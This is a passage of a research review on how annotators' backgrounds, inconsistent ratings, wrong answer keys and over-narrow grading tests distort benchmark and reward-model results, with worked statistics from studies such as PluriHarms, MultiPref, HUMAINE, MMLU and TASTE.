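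*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of prompts and annotators more directly. A hundred people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variance. Thirteen annotator traits explained 2.3%, although ten were statistically significant. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, knowing all thirteen traits would reduce the typical prediction error by about a third of a point. Adding combinations of traits raised the variance explained from 2.3% to 6.9%.

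Even 2.3% may be too high. The trait model had random intercepts for prompts but not for annotators, so its significance tests treated one person's 150 ratings as independent. Thirteen traits unrelated to harm judgements would also explain, by chance, about 13% of the differences among 100 people's averages.

Other studies found little difference between groups of annotators. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*) had 550 people make about 23,000 choices between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Support for the empathetic action was 42% among Americans, among English people and among everyone else. It was 41% among women and 43% among men. The largest gap between sizeable groups was six points, on empathy, between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45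 to 54. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant gender differences in labelling across several language tasks.

Taubenfeld and colleagues report only averages over many dilemmas, without fitting a model, and most of their raters lived in the US or the UK. Averages can hide opposite differences. If conservatives rate anti-Black posts lower and posts in African American English higher, as Sap and colleagues found, their average across both can match the liberals' average.

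### Effects that appear only for some texts

Maurer and colleagues looked for links between annotators' traits and their ratings in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their models included annotator traits, hundreds of text features, and interactions between them, with a statistical penalty that pushed weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN, no annotator trait had a clear effect across all comments, but additional hateful words in a comment raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

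These interactions help explain why small average effects can coexist with real disagreement on particular items. Changing the annotator pool may leave most labels the same and flip a few borderline ones, such as those on slurs against women. But the interactions don't replicate reliably. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 annotators of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Since the halves did not differ systematically, an effect found in only one may reflect which people happened to be in it, or the method may have lacked the power to detect it in the other.

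Uneven assignment of items to annotators can also create false effects. In one dataset, Hindu annotators happened to receive many non-hateful comments containing slang and misspelt words, which made them seem to react differently to such words. This cannot happen in a fully crossed design like that of DICES, where every annotator sees every item.

An annotator's background matters for agreement scores if a system matches some groups' labels more often than others'. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three older language models with individual human labels on four tasks. On a scale where 0.5 means no tilt towards either of two groups, the estimates ran from 0.46 to 0.55. The direction of the tilt varied by dataset. The models agreed more with White annotators on POPQUORN's offensiveness and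 politeness tasks, and more with non-White annotators on the *NLPositionality* toxicity data. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than demographics did. A small tilt of this kind need not change a ranking, since it may raise or lower every model's score alike.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some of the variation that background doesn't explain may not reflect lasting differences between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations used to train chatbots do not record a preference. They draw on research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with the answers they gave to the same questions later.

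Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, rated three identical exchanges 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In each, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered help. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. Based on their own reading, they classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many annotations overall are non-attitudes.

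The PluriHarms ratings give a better idea of how often a person rates equivalent prompts differently, though they include only three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request with different wording.

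Drawing annotators only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped the majority harm label for 17 of 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%). To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by topic and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a topic by the variance expected for random sets of prompts. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The paper's most prominent figure, that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of labels, seems to add the two counts together (28 of 150 is 18.7%).

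More seriously, their measure of inconsistency can make attentive annotators look inconsistent, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the prompts from harmless to dangerous and such annotators should give varied ratings within a topic. By this measure, someone who rates a harmless question about child safety 10 and a request to harm a child 95 is less consistent than someone who rates both 90. The more "consistent" half did rate prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half may therefore have flipped labels by excluding people who draw finer distinctions, rather than people without opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

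The contradictory ratings of identical exchanges are harder to dismiss, and they limit what any study of background can find, because no stable trait can predict a rating that the same person would change on seeing the exchange again. Balancing the annotator pool by demographics would not remove the inconsistency, since age, education, politics and the other recorded traits barely predicted who scored as inconsistent.

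### Which group is right

Suppose most Black annotators call a comment toxic and most White annotators do not. The Black annotators may recognise an insult that the White annotators miss, or they may read hostility into a harmless remark. Both groups may also understand the comment equally well but have different standards for what counts as toxic. The labels would be the same in all three cases, so a larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

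The gap between experts and the crowd in the DICES data is much larger. In-house safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34%. In most of these cases, the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". A system that reproduced the specialists' labels perfectly would score only 66% against the crowd's. The specialists may apply the policy more accurately, since they define the rating guidelines, or the policy may be stricter than the public wants, and the labels alone don't show which.

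Group differences also appear on tasks where answers can be checked. In POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, 459 people each answered about ten questions by highlighting words in a passage. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a stored answer, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high-school education. This gap is not necessarily a difference in correctness, because the stored answer can be wrong. Pei and Jurgens inspected 50 questions where the crowd's answer did not fully match the stored one and found that the crowd was right and the stored answer wrong in 8 of them, which they could tell only by going back to the passage.

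Comparisons between groups also miss shared errors, because a mistake common to every group produces no difference between them.

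## Whether scores hold up when other people write the test labels

New annotators can change many labels without changing which system scores higher, because changes that favour no particular system, such as random label errors, mostly don't affect the ranking. The ranking changes only if the new labels consistently favour some systems, or if two systems' scores were so close that a small shift reverses their order.

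### Test questions from new annotators

For some benchmarks, crowdworkers write the questions as well as the answers, and a few people can produce most of the dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of this kind. In one, the science quiz OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. If the makers split such a dataset at random into training and test questions, the same people will have written both. A model could then gain points by learning, for example, that one prolific worker tends to make the correct option the longest.

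The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on each dataset with and without a tag showing who wrote each question. The tag raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. BERT could often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone, though it did this poorly on MNLI.

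They then made annotator-disjoint splits, in which nobody contributes to both the training and test questions. On OpenBookQA they held out five different groups of five minor contributors. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on these groups' questions than on random test sets of the same size. The 23-point drop comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, but accuracy dropped substantially for all five groups. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

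Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out writers' questions were simply harder. They held out each of the most prolific writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set. If the questions were simply harder, a few examples should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT's accuracy depended on having trained on the same writers' questions. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few writers.

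The closest recent repeat is *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3 8B, a much newer model, to predict individual annotators' ratings on five subjective tasks, including the POPQUORN and DICES data. Knowing which annotator had given a rating improved predictions far more than knowing that person's age, gender, race and education. Neither kind of information helped with annotators absent from the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly with people who had a unique combination of traits, because that combination identified them almost as well as a name would.

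This supports the earlier finding that models learn individual annotators' habits. But the annotators in these tasks rated texts that other people had written, so the study doesn't show whether a current model would lose 23 points on questions from new writers. Developers commonly test current chatbots without first training them on a benchmark's training questions, which removes the main way of learning its writers' habits. Reward models can still benefit from learning annotators' habits, because developers often train and test them on preferences from the same pool of people.

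### Reward models and held-out labellers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who had trained it. Such a test shows that the model has learned to please those people, but not that their judgements capture what the developers care about.

OpenAI later tested reward models on new labellers while developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors and divided them into five groups. It trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of the preferences of new labellers. Guessing would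 get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when the labellers were new.

OpenAI also asked a separate set of contractors, who had produced no training data, to compare the finished models. Like the original labellers, they strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. The original labellers had chosen the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, and a modest difference in taste would not reverse a lead that large.

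Both tests changed the people who wrote the labels but kept much else the same. The five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and put their questions to OpenAI in a shared chat room. The separate contractors had not taken the screening test but came from the same vendors. If everyone these vendors supplied liked long answers, for example, neither test would reveal it.

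### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two pools that differ more, crowdworkers and experts. The main data come from MultiPref, a preference dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers by six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same dataset. Few preference datasets allow this comparison. Jha tried two others and had to drop both, one because its public release lacked annotators' identities.

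The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so half of the expert labels depend on a rule for resolving splits. To avoid this, Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where one group chose a tie and the other a winner. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Even so, the six models ranked in the same order with either group's labels.

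On the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners depends heavily on how one resolves splits. It is 2.5% if every split counts as a tie, and 29.8% under Jha's leaderboard rule, which favoured the first answer whenever either annotator had chosen it. The model ranking depended less on this choice, and four of the five rules left it unchanged. The fifth rule ranked a vote for the first answer above a tie, and a tie above a vote for the second. It moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, where the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first, and notes that the reverse rule moved no model.

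### From six models to ten

Whether a ranking survives a change of annotators depends on how far apart the models are. Across the six models, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the *difference* between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. If the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the chance of a swap across a gap of $g$ points is

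$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

The six win rates span about 20 points. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair a 19.5% chance of swapping ranks. There are nine such pairs, so the chance that at least one swaps is $1 - 0.805^9$, or 0.86. With 20 models, the gaps shrink to 1.1 points and the chance rises to 0.9997.

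The comparison Jha uses to support this extrapolation does little to confirm the formula, because it applies the formula to evenly spaced models, while the real models are unevenly spaced. For six evenly spaced models, the formula gives a 28.1% chance of some change in the order, and when Jha repeatedly resampled the real data, the order changed in 28.2% of the samples. But the gaps between the real models are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. For the 0.8-point gap alone, the formula gives a 38% chance of a swap, and for all five gaps together it gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap. The resampling also reused the same annotators' labels, whereas the formula assumes the shifts are drawn afresh for each model.

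One swapped pair is also enough to count as a change "somewhere in the order". On the ten-model leaderboard, the same formula predicts that only about two of the 45 possible pairs of models would change order, nearly all of them neighbours in the ranking. Still, on a crowded leaderboard, a one-point lead is weak evidence of which model another pool would prefer, and much weaker than a ten-point lead.

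### Disagreement within a pool

Some of the opposite verdicts would have appeared even if all four annotators had come from the same pool. For comparison, MT-Bench, the chat benchmark mentioned earlier, provides data on how often two people from one pool contradict each other. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the benchmark's creators and 58 recruited experts, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to its 80 questions.

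Jha found that the creators and the experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. However, the original vote counts imply that two experts named opposite winners in about 12% of their shared votes, while a creator and an expert did so in about 10%. A creator was therefore no more likely than another expert to reverse an expert's choice, so there is no sign on this benchmark that the choice of group matters beyond ordinary disagreement between individuals.

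MultiPref is harder to assess because it has only two annotators from each pool per item. Suppose all four came from a single pool in which any two people pick the same winner 80% of the time, leaving ties aside. When both pairs were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 3% of the time if every item were equally hard, and about 7% if some items were toss-ups and the rest obvious. With 70% agreement, the figures would be 9% and 14%. Jha's 50.1% includes disagreements about ties, so we can't tell from it which case applies. Chance could therefore explain anywhere from about a third of the 9.2% to all of it.

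The existing data allow a direct test of whether experts and crowdworkers label differently. Two experts and two crowdworkers can split two against two in three ways, only one of which puts the experts against the crowdworkers. If expertise made no difference, the experts would oppose the crowdworkers in a third of these splits. A clearly larger share would show a difference between the groups, but Jha does not report this figure.

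The changes in win rates are better evidence that the two pools really differ. If the comparisons are spread evenly, each model appears in about 3,500 of them, and disagreements that favour no model should move each model's win rate by only about one point. Jha observed a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Individual tastes may explain part of the excess, since only 227 people supplied more than 40,000 judgements, but a real pool effect of a point or two is plausible.

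The reasons annotators disagree also suggest that expertise matters less than one might expect. A graduate degree helps a person notice a wrong explanation but does not settle how long an answer should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of MultiPref pairs on which annotators had clearly disagreed. They judged that answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements, formatting to 20%, and errors to 14%.

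### LLM judges that agree more with the crowd

Developers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure depends on which people they ask. Jha had three openly available models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the domain experts.

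| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

The evidence is weaker in the analysis of all the items, which Jha had chosen in advance as the primary one. The differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, all still in the same direction, but two of the three intervals reached zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences, because companies often train such models on them, but has no record of the training data and so cannot test this.

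This pattern could appear even if the judges don't share the crowd's tastes. If two crowdworkers agree with each other more often than two experts do, their combined labels contain less random variation, and any reasonably good judge will match them more often. Jha reports how often the experts disagreed with each other, but not how often the crowdworkers did. Less selectively recruited labelers can agree more often. In OpenAI's study, the contractors who skipped the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed it.

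Other choices affected the judges more than the choice of pool did. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge had to state its verdict, its verdict stayed the same on just 47.2% of 500 items.

### Leaderboards split by age, politics and language

Some newer leaderboards record who votes and publish separate rankings for different groups. The most detailed is HUMAINE, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

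Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them in both countries. It also led the overall ranking, which weights the votes to match census figures, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

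A change of 2.8 places may reflect only small differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight difference could move one of them past several others. Petrova and colleagues give no baseline showing how far ranks would move between random groups of participants. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered most. The study used only three age bands, so each contained more people than a typical political or ethnic group and should have produced a steadier ranking.

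Some of the age effect may come from differences in topic rather than taste, because people chose what to ask about. If younger participants asked more about programming and older ones more about health, a model better at programming would rank higher among the young even if everyone had the same standards. In MultiPref, by contrast, both pools judged the same answers.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a similar leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. SEAL Showdown's users come from more than 100 countries and vote while using chatbots for their own purposes. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, reports that ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50. By region, ChatGPT led in Europe, tied with Claude and Gemini in Africa and Oceania, and tied with Claude alone elsewhere.

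Those three-way ties may partly reflect a shortage of votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, and smaller groups produce wider intervals and therefore more ties. Africa and Oceania were the two smallest regions, with 8.6% and 2.1% of users, and people aged 55 and over made up only 7.4%. But Gemini's better standing among older users matches the HUMAINE result, which makes both findings more credible.

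Larger reversals appear when votes are grouped by language. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a public website where anyone can compare two chatbots. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would favour different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the figure was 42% to 47%. The groups usually split between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking among people writing in other languages than among those writing in English, although Claude was stronger overall.

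These five pairs are the extremes, so they don't show how often language changes a typical comparison. They also don't show that Polish speakers want different things from a chatbot, since a model may lose votes in Polish because its Polish is worse.

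## Cases where correctness can be checked without the annotators

Comparing two annotator pools shows where they disagree, but not which pool is right. On factual questions, an outside check can show which is right, and which models lose points for correct answers because the answer key is wrong.

### Twelve models against one answer key

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subject areas. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint that tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 of the questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all 12 models gave the same answer, different from the key's, on 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes. The key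 was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the other.

Six disputes remain open. Even if the key turns out to be right in all six, it was wrong in 91% of the 69.

Reviewer bias can't explain most of the result. A reviewer who knows that 12 models' answers contradict a key may be more likely to find fault with it, but MMLU-Redux, a separate expert review, had already corrected 34 of the 63 keys without starting from these models' answers.

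One of the faulty questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The standard identity is

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M),$$

where $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Suppose an American household imports the system for \$500. Imports rise by \$500, so net exports, $X - M$, fall by \$500. Consumption also rises by \$500, and the two changes cancel. GDP measures what a country produces, and nobody in the US produced anything extra. Whoever wrote the key apparently subtracted the import and forgot to add the purchase. The minus sign in front of $M$ makes this an easy mistake, so other people probably share it, and a model that shares it gets the point that the other models lose.

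### Why the 63 wrong keys did not change the ranking

All 12 models lost a point on each of those 63 questions, which lowered every score by a little over one percentage point but can't have changed their ranking. The preprint argues that defective keys weaken comparisons between scores. These particular keys affect only comparisons with a model outside the 12, perhaps an older one that matches the key by answering that imports reduce GDP.

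Wrong keys that divide the models matter more. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models agreed on a different answer from the wrong key for only 34 of those. On the other 51, at least one model matched the wrong key or the models disagreed on a replacement. A model that matched all 51 wrong keys would score 0.9 points higher than one that matched none. The errors found through unanimous dissent affect all these models equally, so this check misses most of the errors that could favour some of them.

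The 34 of 85 also gives a rough idea of how many wrong keys remain. If unanimity exposes 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it exposed imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number could be higher, because models may also make the mistakes that experts overlooked. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but that figure includes other types of error besides wrong keys.

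With 2.9% of the answer keys wrong, a model that is always right would score about 97%, and a lead of up to six points between two models could in principle be spurious. A spurious lead that large would require one model to match nearly every wrong key and the other to match almost none. Scores on single subjects are much less reliable, because the errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions that the MMLU-Redux reviewers analysed contained errors.

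### How far to trust a unanimous panel

Running 12 models costs far less than hiring experts, but the answer key isn't always wrong when all the models disagree with it. How strongly their disagreement suggests an error depends on how hard the questions are.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines. Even among models that scored above 60%, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. So when 12 models all pick the same option against the key, there must be a reason. The option may be correct, or the models may all have picked up the same misconception in training.

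Unanimous answers to medical questions are often wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three medical benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a harder test aimed at experts, the eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. These figures are presumably based on the benchmarks' own answer keys, so some answers counted as wrong may be right.

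But wrong keys can't explain most of the MedXpertQA result. The panel agreed on an answer other than the key's for 23% of all questions (29% × 79%). If 3% of the keys were wrong and the panel caught every one, they would account for only about one in eight of those disagreements. On MMLU, the key was wrong in at least nine out of ten such cases. The results differ because strong models rarely make the same mistake on MMLU's easier questions, so when they all disagree with a key, a wrong key is the more likely explanation.

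One way to test a unanimous answer is to retrieve evidence against it and ask the panel again. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this changed the majority answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the panel had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. A reversal is therefore a useful warning, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

Other researchers treat unanimous disagreement with the answer key as a reason to review a question, not as proof that the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) took this approach with MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions for models that process both images and text. On 134 of them (8.9%), every readable model answer was the same and differed from the key. The paper calls these questions "candidates" for human review. Its panel had only three models, and on 17 of the 134 questions only two gave a readable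 answer, so coincidental agreement is a greater concern than with 12 models.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. For one, independent evidence suggested that the answer key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Removing all 140 questions the paper flagged changed the average gap between the two methods it compared from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points, so in this case the suspect labels hardly affected the conclusion.

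### Do models gain by reproducing wrong keys?

The 61 questions that Yue and Vance's models answered correctly show that correct answers are penalised when the answer key is wrong. They don't show that any model gained by copying a wrong key, because none did on those questions.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* looked for such gains by comparing models' scores on faulty and sound questions in seven of the subjects with the most errors. It argues that a model shouldn't be able to give the original key's answer to a faulty question, so models that do may have memorised the test. Memorisation is possible, because some models, given only the text of an MMLU question, produce its original answer options word for word, which they could hardly do without having seen the test in training.

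However, a model can match a wrong key for other reasons. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the keyed one a quarter of the time. A model that mistakenly treats imports as lowering GDP will match the key on the entertainment system question even if the question was new to it. And if a question is ambiguous, the keyed answer may follow from a reasonable reading of it.

Changing the question, for example so that the household imports a German car instead, would help tell these explanations apart. A model with the misconception will still answer that GDP falls, while a model that had memorised the old key may reason its way to the right answer. Shuffling the options would expose a model that had memorised only the letter. A researcher could also count how often a model's wrong answers fall on the keyed option rather than on the other wrong ones, since pure guessing would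 spread them evenly.

A model's score rises equally whether the model memorised the answer key or shares a misconception with whoever wrote it. New questions on the same subjects would stop memorisation from raising the score, but a shared misconception would still raise it if the people who wrote the new key held it too.

### Tests that accept only one correct solution

Even when the answer key is right, a correct answer can lose points because it isn't written the way the key's author wrote it. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists grading faults alongside ambiguous questions and incorrect keys, and gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader marked "5 dollars" wrong.

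The same fault is harder to spot in programming benchmarks because a computer, not an annotator, checks whether each program passes the tests, but a person still wrote those tests. If a benchmark reuses a bug that a programmer has already fixed, it may also reuse the tests that accompanied the fix, and those can depend on that programmer's choices.

Suppose a function crashes when a customer has no orders, and a user files a bug report requesting a clear error message. The original programmer made the function return the message "No orders found", and the test checks for exactly those words. A solution that returns "This customer has no orders" fixes the bug but fails the test. Or the programmer may have moved part of the work into a new helper function, which the test calls by name. A correct solution that has no helper function, or gives it another name, will then fail, even though the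 bug report contains no hint of the name.

Such tests favour a model that has memorised the original fix. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks have such tests. A model that solves 80% of the tasks in its own way, with the same success rate on both kinds of task, would score 72%. A model that solves only 75%, but reproduces the original programmer's code wherever the tests require it, would score 75%. It would rank higher despite solving fewer tasks because the score rewards imitation, as in the earlier comparison of two models.

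An independent check of the tests is fairly simple to design, though it takes work. Several programmers who have not seen the original fix solve the task from the bug report alone, and reviewers confirm that their programs do what the report asked. If a confirmed solution fails the tests, the tests are too narrow. This check would miss tests that are too weak and pass programs that don't work, because it uses only correct programs.

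### Research proposals and three people's preferences

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, has no research results to check its labels against. Each gold label is one researcher's strongly confident preference, and the ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. A model's score on TASTE mostly measures its agreement with three of them. Baig and colleagues report that those three supplied 79 of the 92 gold labels, and that one of them supplied 38.

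Other researchers did tend to agree with those three, and the 77% estimate measures that agreement. The estimate is fairly uncertain. To limit repetition, Baig and colleagues dropped pairs that reused the same few proposals, and other ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave estimates from 70% to 82%. Leaving out four proposals that still appear ten times each gives 70%. A more conventional measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs meet that condition.

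Discussion may explain only part of the headline rise from 53% to 68%, because the 68% also reflects a filter for strong confidence. Across all preferences, agreement after discussion was only 49%. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose from 59% (70 comparisons) to 68% (58 comparisons). That nine-point difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Averaging the two discussion partners' scores gave 57%, which suggests that any benefit came from the conversation itself.

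Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 of the researchers' disagreements by main cause, based on their conversations. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. Doing the research might settle those disagreements even if discussion doesn't. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so a model can match the label only by sharing the labeller's priorities.

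### Nineteen scores close to coin-flipping

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. The models scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of 51.8% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Among 19 random guessers, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%.

So the spread of scores is almost no evidence that the models differ. There is separate evidence that the top model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance. As it spent more effort on reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It was the only model to improve in both versions.

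The standard prompt tells the model to predict how one particular researcher judged the proposals, and to predict that person's taste, "not your own". An alternative prompt asks for the model's own judgement. Fable 5 scored 60% with either prompt, while Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 51% when told to imitate the researcher and 62% when judging for itself. Across all the models, neither prompt was consistently better at getting them to match the researcher's judgements.

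Models imitated the researchers more literally when given examples of the researchers' past scores. In explaining one choice, a model described the researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the techniques that person tended to mark down. Baig and colleagues therefore left such examples out of the standard test. BERT's score rose in a similar way when Geva and colleagues gave it the identity of each question's writer.

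### What a score below chance can mean

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% on TASTE, nine points below chance. Luck is enough to explain this, since a random guesser would do that badly about 6% of the time, and one such score is expected among 19 guessers.

A model with no information about what the labellers like would score 50%. If a score stays below that over many more pairs, the model's choices must be related to the labels, but in the wrong direction, so reversing every choice would give a score above 50%.

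TASTE contains a likely example. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same research question. When the prompt included that question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, and the average was 33%. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average rose to 47%. The models' explanations suggest that they scored lower with the question because they often favoured the proposal that answered it more directly. The instructions, which the models also saw, told the researchers not to judge on that basis. Because all the models saw the same 18 pairs, this is much weaker evidence than 19 independent results, but the higher average without the question fits this explanation well.

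The models also seem to have valued novelty less than the researchers did, though they could apparently recognise it. When five models judged which proposal in a pair was more novel, their ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. The same ratings were almost unrelated to most of those models' own preferences, which followed importance instead.

A model's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the researchers' labels, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose that running the research would eventually show which proposal in each pair was better. A perfect judge's score would then equal the share of labels that were right, so it would fall below 50% only if most labels were wrong. An imperfect judge's score is harder to interpret. If the model and the labels each pick the better proposal 60% of the time, they could agree on anywhere from 20% to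 100% of the pairs, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. They would agree on 52% if their mistakes were unrelated. A model that judges better than chance could therefore score below 50% or as high as 100%.

### Scoring research judgement by results

TasteVal measures models against experts' results, but a model gets no credit for choosing the experiments an expert would have chosen. Each of the eight tasks gives the model 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to get the best result it can. If the model takes 20 hours to match what the best expert attempt achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

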